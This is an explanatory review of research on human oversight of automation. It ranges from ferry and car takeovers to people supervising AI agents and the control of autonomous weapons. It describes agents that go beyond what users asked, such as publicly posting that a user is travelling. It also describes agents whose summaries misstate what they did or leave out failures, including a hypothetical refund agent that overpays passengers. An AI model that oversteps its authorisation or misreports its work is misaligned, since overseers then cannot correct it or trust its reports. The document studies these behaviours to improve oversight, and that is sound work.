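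Showing how confident the machine is may not solve the problem either. In the same kind of task, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found a benefit from transparency but none from confidence information. This conflicts with Mercado's result for uncertainty, perhaps because operators can learn what to check from a statement like "it is uncertain how fog will affect speed" but not from a percentage.

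### Null results and misplaced trust

Some studies found no benefit. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots map a simulated wildfire with four drones. Half the time, the pilots had an assistant that displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, recommended what to do as the risk rose, and gave reasons if the pilot typed "why". Average self-rated awareness was 27.25 with the assistant and 27.40 without it. Performance, workload and trust didn't differ significantly either. With ten pilots, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the awareness scores came from SART, which doesn't test what pilots know about the situation. The pilots did seem to prefer having the assistant.

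Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This is compatible with the gains that Tatasciore and colleagues found, because their six experiments used nearly the same task and displays, whereas studies from different laboratories use "transparency" to mean very different things. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, make this inconsistency their main complaint about the tests of Chen's model. The same level of the model contains different information from one study to the next, and sometimes one display puts the same item at two levels. Skraaning and colleagues consider the model unproven as a guide to design.

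More explanation can also increase mental workload. Avetisyan and colleagues showed 340 people online videos of a self-driving car in uncertain situations, with explanations that covered perception alone, perception and comprehension, or all three levels of awareness, including projection. Reported trust and mental workload were both highest with the second version. Explanations directed people's attention to the right objects, but nobody had to drive, so the study can't show whether they would have taken over in time. An earlier simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues, which Avetisyan and colleagues describe, tested that. Drivers whose car told them only how it was acting, such as "the car is braking", drove worse and tried to take back control. Those who also heard why, such as "obstacle ahead", drove most safely but had the highest workload.

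Trust can rise for bad reasons. The National Academies cite studies in which explanations made people rely on a system more even when they contained no meaningful new information. The danger of misplaced trust is clearest in driving. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2018 experiment by Victor and colleagues with highly but not perfectly reliable automation. When the test car met a conflict it couldn't handle, 28% of participants crashed, mainly because they trusted the automation so much. The same review includes a ship simulator study that found no such pattern: the trainee officer who trusted the autopilot most was the fastest to notice an autopilot failure. Since people who trust a machine often, but not always, neglect to watch it, display designers should measure how well people monitor the machine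 rather than how much they trust it.

### Nuclear crews and ships' officers

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency on licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. In the first two experiments, crews performed better when displays revealed the normally hidden automatic devices that control and protect individual pieces of plant equipment. In the third experiment, software carried out whole procedures, and a display showing what it was doing brought no such benefit.

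One possible reason is that a device that closes a valve above a certain pressure is simple enough for a symbol beside the valve to show everything the crew needs to know about it. Software working through a procedure has a history, a plan and a reason for each step, and the crew must follow all of these as well as the plant. The experiments can't confirm this explanation, because the displays differed as well as the automation. But the ferry's software and AI agents are more like the procedural software, and Skraaning and Jamieson warn designers not to assume that the benefit carries over.

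Hiding automation completely is riskier still. In some fields, such as remote control and computer networks, engineers call a system transparent when users don't notice it. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing-through" transparency and contrast it with the "seeing-into" kind that human factors researchers want. Their cautionary example is MCAS, a function on the Boeing 737 MAX that pushed the aeroplane's nose down automatically. Emails between its developers and the regulator show that Boeing meant it to run unnoticed. Pilots therefore had little chance of understanding it when it misfired, and two of the aircraft crashed.

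The evidence from the setting most like the ferry's is more encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship's navigators interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings by itself. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency in this setting affected awareness and task performance but not workload, and concludes that safe supervision depends on transparency. However, the ferry's operator must also notice when a display needs interpreting, which is harder than interpreting it when asked.

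### When the machine tracks the person

Information can also flow from the human to the robot. In a 2013 model that Bhaskara summarises, Lyons argued that a robot should track who is responsible for which task and its human partner's state. If it detects that the person is tired or distressed, it should alert them and then suggest that it take on more of the work or, where safety requires it, take control.

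Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from automation and compared the signals a car could use to predict how long a driver will need to take over. Where the driver is looking and whether their hands and feet are near the controls have proved reliable signals across many studies, and a car can read them almost instantly. Heart rate and other bodily signals might reveal more about a driver's state of mind, but they are noisy and vary between people, so Liang and colleagues would treat them as optional.

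Even an accurate fatigue reading can be ambiguous. Liang and colleagues note that fatigue can come from too much work or from long, monotonous monitoring. An overloaded operator needs the software to take over some tasks, whereas a bored one needs something to do, and more automation would push them further out of the loop. Liang and colleagues recommend combining several kinds of measure to reduce false detections. On the ferry, the number of vessels assigned to the operator would probably distinguish overload from boredom better than any wrist sensor.

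Researchers know much less about how information about users reaches the machine and changes what it does than they know about displays. *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming* (Holder, Huang and colleagues) reports that far fewer studies have looked at this direction. Software that has mislabelled the boat has no reason to expect the operator to be worried, so even a perfect reading of the operator wouldn't help it.

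### Hands first, understanding later

In cars that let the driver read or watch a film, takeover time is the interval between the car's request that the driver take over and the start of manual driving. Researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. Some say it starts when the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Liang and colleagues say it starts with the first deliberate action, which studies usually identify as turning the wheel by more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down.

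The difference matters because drivers put their hands back on the wheel largely by reflex. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready varied little between situations, even though some were much harder to understand. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* found a similar pattern among thirty people in a simulator. They took over after 3.12 seconds on average, regardless of how far ahead they could see or how close the car in front was. The time they then needed to get the car under control did depend on the gap and on how the car in front was accelerating or braking.

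A driver can grab the wheel without knowing anything about the road, but to choose whether to brake or change lanes, they must find the other cars, work out which ones matter and predict where they will go. The awareness they lost while reading returns in stages, and they can have their hands on the wheel before the later stages are complete.

Liang and colleagues cite an analysis of 520 cases from published studies, in which the mean takeover time was 2.72 seconds and individual studies' means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. They also calculated a mean of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers had reported. Neither average is a safe design target, because takeover times have a long tail and a fair number of drivers need far more than the mean. Takeover times also depend on how much time is available. Drivers who have longer tend to use it, and they usually drive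 better afterwards.

Designers must therefore choose the time budget, the interval between the request and the point where the automation reaches its limit. Liang and colleagues divide it in two:

Time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer is the time left after the takeover for the driver to steady the car and carry out a manoeuvre. In the studies that suggested a suitable time budget, the takeover took 2.65 seconds on average and the buffer was 6 seconds. Many experiments give drivers seven seconds in total, but some found that awareness was still low after that. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites three studies that show the best warning time depends on what researchers measure. Drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning and most safely with six or seven, and their awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds.

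A longer time budget is not always better, because drivers who get the request too early may see no reason for it and treat it as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore favour a budget that adapts to the driver and the situation, so that a car might warn someone watching a film earlier than someone watching the road. They call this approach promising but in need of further testing. It also assumes that the car can predict when it will need help. In tests with two real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that when the steering automation failed to hold the lane, the request came only about half a second before the car left it.

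The ferry's low speed gives a remote operator more time to take over than a driver has. During an average takeover, a car at 130 kilometres per hour travels nearly 100 metres, while the ferry at six knots travels about eight metres. Even if the operator took 30 seconds to understand the situation before acting, the ferry would cover less than a third of the distance to the sailing boat, and it could slow down in the meantime. But the software detects no problem, so it never sends the operator a takeover request.

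### Keeping the person at work

Displays and alerts help people who have already lost track. Designers can also try to prevent people from losing track by leaving them enough of the job to keep them thinking, but people sometimes do that part worse than the machine would.

A rough calculation shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Let m be the rate at which the software makes dangerous mistakes, and let the operator catch a share c₁ of them while only watching and a larger share c₂ while choosing the manoeuvres. Operators who choose will also make dangerous mistakes of their own, at a rate e. Giving them the choice reduces collisions only if

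e < m × (c₂ − c₁)

Suppose the software makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 crossings, and an operator who takes a more active part catches eight in ten of these mistakes instead of four. The extra catches stop one mistake per 25,000 crossings, so the active role improves safety only if the operator adds fewer uncaught mistakes than that, which is a hard standard for a person to meet. If the software made one mistake in 1,000 crossings, the limit would be one in 2,500. Keeping the operator active therefore becomes harder to justify as the software improves.

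Intermediate automation, in which the machine and the person share each task, is one way to restore the shared picture. In the pooled experiments on degrees of automation, no middle setting avoided the trade-off, so a designer should expect to give up some routine performance. Verhagen's thesis describes a recent example, a robot for searching burning buildings. Firefighters usually steer such robots by camera, which is difficult in smoke. Verhagen's robot proposes the next place to go, explains why, and drives there itself, while people stay involved at every stage. Verhagen tested it with people in person and showed videos of it to firefighting experts and laypeople, and concluded that the robot needs further refinement and its users need training.

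The thesis also found the first signs that people who act jointly with a machine judge more accurately how far to trust it. In simulated decisions with moral stakes, participants preferred being more involved to giving the machine more autonomy. This preference is a reason to expect firefighters to accept such a robot, but it is little evidence of whether they would search a building better with it.

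A second option is to automate the information and leave the decision to the person. The pooled experiments offered thin evidence that people handle failures better this way. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave people different amounts of information about unmanned vehicles, with or without a recommendation. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. People seemed to study the information harder without one, as the theory predicts, but extra information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Removing the software's advice would thus probably make decisions in ordinary crossings slower and somewhat worse, but leave the operator better prepared for the rare crossing that goes wrong.

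The third option is adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance. These results support using it to reduce overload, but it may not keep operators aware of the situation, because a system that takes over when they are busy also removes them from the task when the most is happening.

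Shifting tasks between the operator and the system on a schedule might do more for awareness and skill. Suppose the operator steered one crossing in twenty by hand, and this was enough to keep their catch rate at eight in ten. The limit on their own mistakes would then apply to the average over all twenty crossings, so they could make one uncaught mistake in every 1,250 crossings they steered, instead of one in 25,000. Nobody knows whether one in twenty is enough. Every switch is also a handover, and Holder and colleagues advise designers to make each one clear to both sides, with time to prepare and any background the new controller needs. On a ferry, the obvious place for the handover is at the pier, before the boat departs.

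## Can people oversee AI agents that work faster than they can follow?

The ferry moves slowly enough for its operator to follow, but much of the software that people now supervise works too fast for that. Suppose a storm cancels a day of crossings, and a manager at the ferry company asks an AI agent to refund the passengers. The agent reads several hundred bookings, writes and runs a program to calculate what each passenger is owed, pays the refunds and emails the passengers. Twenty minutes later it reports that it has finished, but it has overlooked that some passengers had already received partial refunds, so the company has overpaid them.

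The manager has less evidence to work with than the ferry's operator. The operator can compare the label "buoy" with the slack sails on the video, whereas the manager has only a page of code and the agent's own summary. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such summaries can misstate the reasons for an agent's actions or leave out failures. The task is also more open-ended than a crossing. Agents are useful because they can choose their own steps toward a result, so developers can't list and test every possible sequence beforehand.

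The office manager also has two conflicting roles, because they want the refunds finished but have to delay them by checking. On the ferry, those roles are split between the company, which wants the crossing to finish on time, and the operator, who is paid to watch for trouble.

### An hour of work, two hours of review

As an illustration of the scale, suppose the agent takes 200 actions an hour that need someone's approval. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed people as they approved or refused an agent's requests. The median decision took 16 seconds with a plain prompt and 39 seconds with a full log of what the agent had done so far. The share of the actions that one person can review is:

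Share = 3,600 ÷ (actions per hour × seconds per decision)

With the log, the manager can review 3,600 ÷ (200 × 39), or about 46%, of the agent's requests. Reviewing all of them would take 130 minutes for each hour of the agent's work. With the plain prompt, it would take 53 minutes, so the manager could just keep up, but participants who had only that prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. If the manager starts a second agent, or the first becomes twice as fast, the share the manager can review falls by half.

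### Approval fatigue

Many people pay less and less attention to an agent's requests for permission because there are so many of them, and eventually stop reading them. This is called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and found that the burden of reviewing the agents' actions had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to be of much use, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files.

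Surveys and interviews have found similar results. Only three of the sixteen participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reported reading such prompts carefully, and thirteen had chosen "Always Allow" to make them go away. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. So when users approve nearly everything, a company can't conclude that they trust the agent.

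These are mostly people's accounts of their own habits, which don't show how many bad actions get through. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) measured this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Fatigue can't explain much of what they let through, because the session took about eleven minutes. Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes, since 30 of the 34 people in this group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

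Two other groups were given fewer prompts. The second group set standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but the group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. Its members chose "ask me" for 81% of their rules, then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The third group was asked only about ten actions that an AI model had picked out, and it blocked 53.9% of overreach, slightly less than the group with 18 prompts. However, the model had picked out all seven overreaching actions, which a model in real use might not do.

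People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, but that feeling was a poor guide to what they had let through. Drivers' belief that Autopilot makes them more aware is similarly unreliable.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues see approval fatigue as part of a larger decline, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". A stream of routine decisions encourages quick judgements, but checking an agent's plan requires slow, deliberate thought. The person's own skills also fade from lack of practice. Developers may then use the person's approvals to train the agent's next version. If tired people are quickest to approve confident plans that are easy to skim, training will favour such plans, and the next version will be harder to oversee.

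The early steps of this argument have decent support. Human factors research has documented the out-of-the-loop problem since Bainbridge, and there is no reason to expect people overseeing software agents to avoid it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, found that they struggled to review code written by agents and sometimes treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Besides reacting to mistakes, the developers set limits beforehand, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

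The evidence for lasting decline is thinner. Much of it comes from people who used AI to do a task, not people overseeing an agent. One study that Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model, but this was measured while they wrote, so it can't show that they lost any ability afterwards. The training loop is an inference, which Mitchell and colleagues label "potential". They present no case in which the same overseers caught fewer of an agent's errors after months on the job. Their position paper is plausible, but its evidence doesn't fully support its slogan.

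Mitchell and colleagues answer several objections, including that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as the plan unfolds. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to form stable habits.

Better explanations and logs may solve part of the problem, but reading an explanation takes the same attention that fatigue uses up, and no display can shorten a shift that is too long. This is consistent with the mixed results for transparency on ferries and in cars.

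The most ambitious objection is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers can make agents reliably do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if those preferences come from inattentive people. Still, a more reliable agent could do less harm overall despite weaker oversight, as with the ferry's upgraded software.

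### Looks fine to me

It is easier to test whether people can catch an agent's mistakes when they do check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote the code, and participants could read it, edit it, run it with their own examples or question the agent. Before they could hand it over, the code had to pass automatic checks, which the instructions said covered only basic functionality.

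Each participant went through three conditions twice. In one, the agent's code was correct. In another, it had a silent defect, which broke a requirement but passed the checks. In the third, it had a blatant defect, which made the checks fail and came with a comment explaining the problem.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%). They were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five.

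Very few had simply waved the code through. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each person got:

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but failed to fix it | 4 |
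| Fixed the defect | 28 |

One task, much like the ferry company's refunds, was to add up a member's charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not. To think of the refund test, a person has to ask how this particular program could go wrong. Someone can feel diligent after asking the agent to "check the code" without having answered that question.

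People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Part of the gap is time spent fixing the defect, so it doesn't prove that looking for longer would have helped. Those who succeeded also went without typing for 62% of the time, against 43% for those who failed, probably because they were reading and thinking. An employer who judged reviewers by their on-screen activity might reward the wrong ones. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

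Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a blatant one, they fixed 12 of 24 (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed one of 11 (9.1%). If the effect fades that quickly, it would be little help to people supervising a reliable agent, whose mistakes may be hundreds of tasks apart. But only six people contributed to the lower figure, and two more successes would have tripled it. Across all the tasks, participants did about as well after seeing a blatant defect as before (40% against 39%). Dissanayake and colleagues reasonably call the finding suggestive.

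In the same experiment, participants with more experience of AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects, which suggests that exposure alone doesn't teach people to oversee them. Programming skill did seem to help. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. After participants saw how their first three solutions had turned out, their success rate rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before, but chose and interpreted them better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since there was no comparison group without feedback.

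All of this evidence comes from short tasks with planted defects, which varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. Real projects are larger, so a defect could be in more places. The participants also had more reason than usual to be suspicious, because two-thirds of the agent's solutions were wrong. On the other hand, one participant admitted to trying less hard because nothing important depended on the result.

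### What should the agent's record show?

An agent usually leaves a trace, which records its plan, actions and stated reasons. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use the trace of an agent that browses the web for them. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology company.

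The first used an ordinary trace, which listed every step with summaries and screenshots. Participants found it wordy and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the answer. In one task the agent had to compare an aquarium's annual passes with its daily tickets, and ten of twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six of them the agent had failed to find the child's price and estimated it instead. Half of those participants noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer.

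The second study compared three shorter records of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the steps in order. A citation record explained the answer in a paragraph with links to screenshots. A specification listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed along the way. When the agent's answer was wrong, the results were:

| Record | Wrong answers identified | Average time |
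|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

The flowchart did worst because a series of steps can be sensible even when one of them is done badly. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. The comparison is rough, since each record came with different tasks, but the specification's list of assumptions can reveal mistakes that a log of actions can't. The refund agent's log doesn't show that it ignored earlier refunds, because ignoring them wasn't a step it took. A line reading "assumed that nobody has received a refund yet" would have shown the manager what to check.

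In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full trace and compared this design with the ordinary trace. With the new design, people took an average of 230 seconds to correctly spot an error, down from 271. But they were only slightly more accurate, judging 37 of 48 answers correctly compared with 35 of 48. They were also more confident when they wrongly accepted a bad answer, with an average rating of 4.8 out of seven, up from 3.6. The study had twelve participants, so these estimates are imprecise, and the difference in speed is compatible with no effect.

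The rise in confidence may have come from the ticks beside the requirements. The researchers added these ticks by hand, based on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the screen showed a green tick. Like the ferry's "mooring buoy" label, the tick made the machine's mistake look like the result of a check.

### Three months on the job

Hour-long experiments can't show what oversight is like as regular work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months as part of their job. The assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Each tutor read at least five of its logged conversations a week and wrote feedback on how it should have behaved. The tutors were reviewing a chatbot after the fact, not a multi-step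 agent.

The workload was manageable, and the tutors could largely decide how to do the work. But the repetition wore on them, and so did not knowing whether their feedback made any difference. For most of the term it made none, because the lecturer wanted to assess its quality first. The research team used it to change the assistant only once, in the ninth week. The tutors brought up the task less and less in their weekly meetings.

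The tutors also lacked a shared idea of what the assistant was supposed to do. One tutor realised that they had objected to a behaviour in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. The tutors couldn't reliably identify errors because nobody had defined what an error was. Awareness in Endsley's sense was not the main difficulty, since they could read every word at their own pace.

In the final weeks the researchers added features to the interface. Tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other, but they still doubted whether the work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but someone in charge has to set the standard and act on the feedback.

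The study supports Mitchell and colleagues' claim about motivation but does not test their claim about declining ability. It did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught, either early or late in the term. Live supervision of every conversation looks hopeless, since the assistant had 2,493 interactions with students over the term.

### Checkpoints at consequential steps

People who can't review all of an agent's work need to review the right parts of it. Checkpoints can help by making the agent stop until a person has looked at its work so far. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, tested checkpoints with 48 people who monitored a simulated agent and repaired its mistakes. Checkpoints along the way cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

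Their model places checkpoints to save time, and a simplified version shows the trade-off. Let a check take c minutes and each step of the agent's work t minutes, and let p be the chance of an error at each step. If the person checks every n steps, an error wastes about n ÷ 2 steps on average. The cost per step is then c ÷ n for checking plus p × t × n ÷ 2 for repeated work, which is lowest when:

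n = √(2c ÷ (p × t))

If a check takes one minute, a step takes half a minute and each step has a 4% chance of error, the best interval between checks is ten steps, and about one check in three finds an error. If the agent becomes a hundred times more reliable, the best interval grows to a hundred steps, and only one check in 25 finds an error. The schedule is still efficient, but the checker now has very little reason to expect a mistake.

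The formula also counts every error as lost time, but the ferry company can't undo an overpayment by repeating the step. So the manager should have a checkpoint before the agent pays anyone, even if the agent rarely makes mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues recommend grouping related actions for review, so the manager would check all the refunds together.

An earlier checkpoint may also be worthwhile. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the typical run, the original error came 18% of the way through, long before its effects were obvious. In 72% of runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. In one example, an agent that needed information from a colleague asked the wrong person, then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.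 A person who checked after ten turns would probably have noticed the problem. However, an AI model did the analysis, and nobody tested whether human reviewers would have spotted the evidence.

### Evidence chosen for the decision

A checkpoint helps only if the person can tell from the screen whether to approve. Hossain and colleagues tested this with 80 people, who made twelve decisions each. In their example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only", and the agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The request looks harmless unless the person knows that the report contains the raw invoices. Each group of 20 saw a different amount of information:

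| What people saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

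The last version stated in one place that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the steps that showed this, but it did not say whether that was allowed. Most of the improvement over the plain prompt came from having more information. It is less certain that organising the information helped. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the last version than with the full log, but the data are compatible with anything from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

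This is still the most promising remedy that has been properly tested on people, but it has two weaknesses outside the laboratory. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay alert, and the statements of consequences were always correct. To state the consequences correctly in the refund example, the software would have to work out that earlier refunds mattered, which the agent failed to do.

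Other researchers are trying to automate that selection. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) organise an agent's record so that a second AI model can pick out the decisions a user should verify, along with the evidence for each. Most of the eight models they tried performed better with this method. They have not tested whether it helps human overseers catch more mistakes.

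### Planted errors, rotation and practice

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer finds them. The ferry company could add a fictitious passenger who has already had a partial refund, then remove the entry before any payment goes out. A manager who misses it may need a break, a change of task or more training. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of this with people who oversee agents, but participants in *Looks Fine to Me* improved after learning which defects they had missed, which gives some reason for optimism.

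Planted errors would also show overseers how many mistakes they catch, which most never find out. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. A manager who finds 12 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Overseers may also learn to look for the kind of error the company tends to plant, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results for surveillance.

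A gentler way to keep people thinking is to have them commit to their own answer before seeing the agent's. If the manager estimated the total refund first, a large overpayment would stand out. Mitchell and colleagues mention early evidence that users may like such systems less, so the people who need them most might switch them off.

Rotation, enforced breaks and regular practice without AI are the least tested remedies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend all three, drawing on research into fatigue and skill loss, but again report no trials with overseers of agents. Overseers would probably have to rotate to a different kind of work, since the tutors' experience suggests that switching to another set of logs would do little to relieve boredom.

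The case for practice is somewhat better, because the stronger programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* caught more of the silent defects. But this is only a correlation, and it doesn't show how much practice would preserve a skill or whether it would revive a faded one. The ferry company could test this by having half its managers process one in every twenty batches of refunds by hand, then comparing after a year how many planted errors each half caught.

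## How much must a commander know before a weapon acts?

The demand that people keep "meaningful" control of machines arose over weapons, partly because a commander can't take back a strike on the wrong truck. It also arose because an autonomous weapon is designed to attack without its user knowing the specific target. The commander gives the weapon a target profile, such as the shape and heat of a missile launcher, and the weapon attacks whatever its sensors match to that profile. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns that users will probably not know whom or what such a weapon will strike, or when and where.

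The laws of war require somebody to know these things, at least roughly. Anyone who plans an attack must distinguish military targets from civilians and their property, take feasible precautions, and call the attack off if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Only people have these duties, since the law doesn't bind machines. A commander therefore has to judge whether an attack would be lawful even when they can't say what the weapon will hit.

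In 2013 Article 36, a British organisation, called for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. The phrase spread through the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that began in Geneva the next year. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), a briefing for delegates, bases the demand on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", isn't in control in any substantive sense.

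The second premise has the larger consequences. Someone who presses the button when prompted has the authority and the means to fire but lacks knowledge, and Roff and Moyes don't count authority and means as control without it. So a government can't meet the demand just by adding an approval button to an autonomous weapon.

Roff and Moyes treat "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" mainly as a placeholder for a standard that governments still had to negotiate. They argue that people have more control over a technology if it is predictable, reliable and transparent, if they can act in time, and if someone is accountable. The user must also understand the outcome they want, the technology and the surroundings in which it will operate. Philosophers have since developed the phrase into a theory of moral responsibility, while campaigners and governments have argued about the wording.

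### Adequate, full or appropriate?

Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy missile launchers in a valley. The drone circles for up to two hours, selects a vehicle that matches its target profile, and dives at it. Three standards would require different things of this commander.

Article 36's standard, also from 2013, requires "adequate contextual information" about the target area and a deliberate action by the operator to start the attack. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of academics, has a stricter standard. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, which Sharkey wrote as ICRAC's chair, requires "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area". The US Department of Defense's directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and substantially revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate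 levels of human judgment over the use of force".

| Standard | What the commander must know | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | What is in the target area, why the weapon proposes this object, what the mission is for and what the strike will do | Before the action that starts each attack |
| ICRAC | Everything relevant about the target area, including changes since the planning stage | On starting a specific attack, with the ability to notice later changes |
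| Directive 3000.09 | Enough to judge how, when, where and why to use force, with no fixed amount | Mainly before activating the weapon |

Article 36's standard requires the drone's commander to know why it has picked this vehicle and what is next to it. That seems to require a new decision before each dive. But if the whole two-hour flight counts as one attack, knowing the valley well at launch might be adequate. The standard therefore depends as much on the meaning of "individual attack" as on the meaning of "adequate".

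If "full" awareness means knowing everything in the valley, nobody can have it, not even an officer watching through binoculars. Endsley's definition of situation awareness avoids this problem by covering only what matters within a certain volume of time and space. If ICRAC's "full" means everything the commander's role requires, it comes close to Article 36's "adequate". ICRAC still asks for more in other respects, including active mental participation, time to deliberate and a way to stop the attack quickly.

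The American wording deliberately leaves the amount of judgement open. US officials have argued that the right amount depends on the weapon and the mission, and that judgement over the use of force doesn't require manual control. The drone could satisfy the directive if the commander chose the valley, the hours and the type of target carefully, even if nobody watched it dive. But the directive also requires such weapons to keep to a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or request further input.

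The standards also specify different things: the information a person must have (Article 36), a person's state of mind (ICRAC) and a property of the design (the Pentagon). An inspector can check the design on paper and see whether the right information reaches the screen. To find out whether the commander has taken it in, someone has to ask the commander questions with correct answers, as researchers do when they freeze a simulation.

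Some weapons already in service show why governments resist the stricter wording. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has used since the 1970s, can detect, track and shoot down an incoming missile by itself. A German system for protecting vehicles reacts in under 400 milliseconds. Nobody can deliberate that fast, so a literal reading of either of the campaigners' standards would forbid weapons that few people object to. A flexible standard permits them but leaves each government to decide what is appropriate.

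### Is approval enough?

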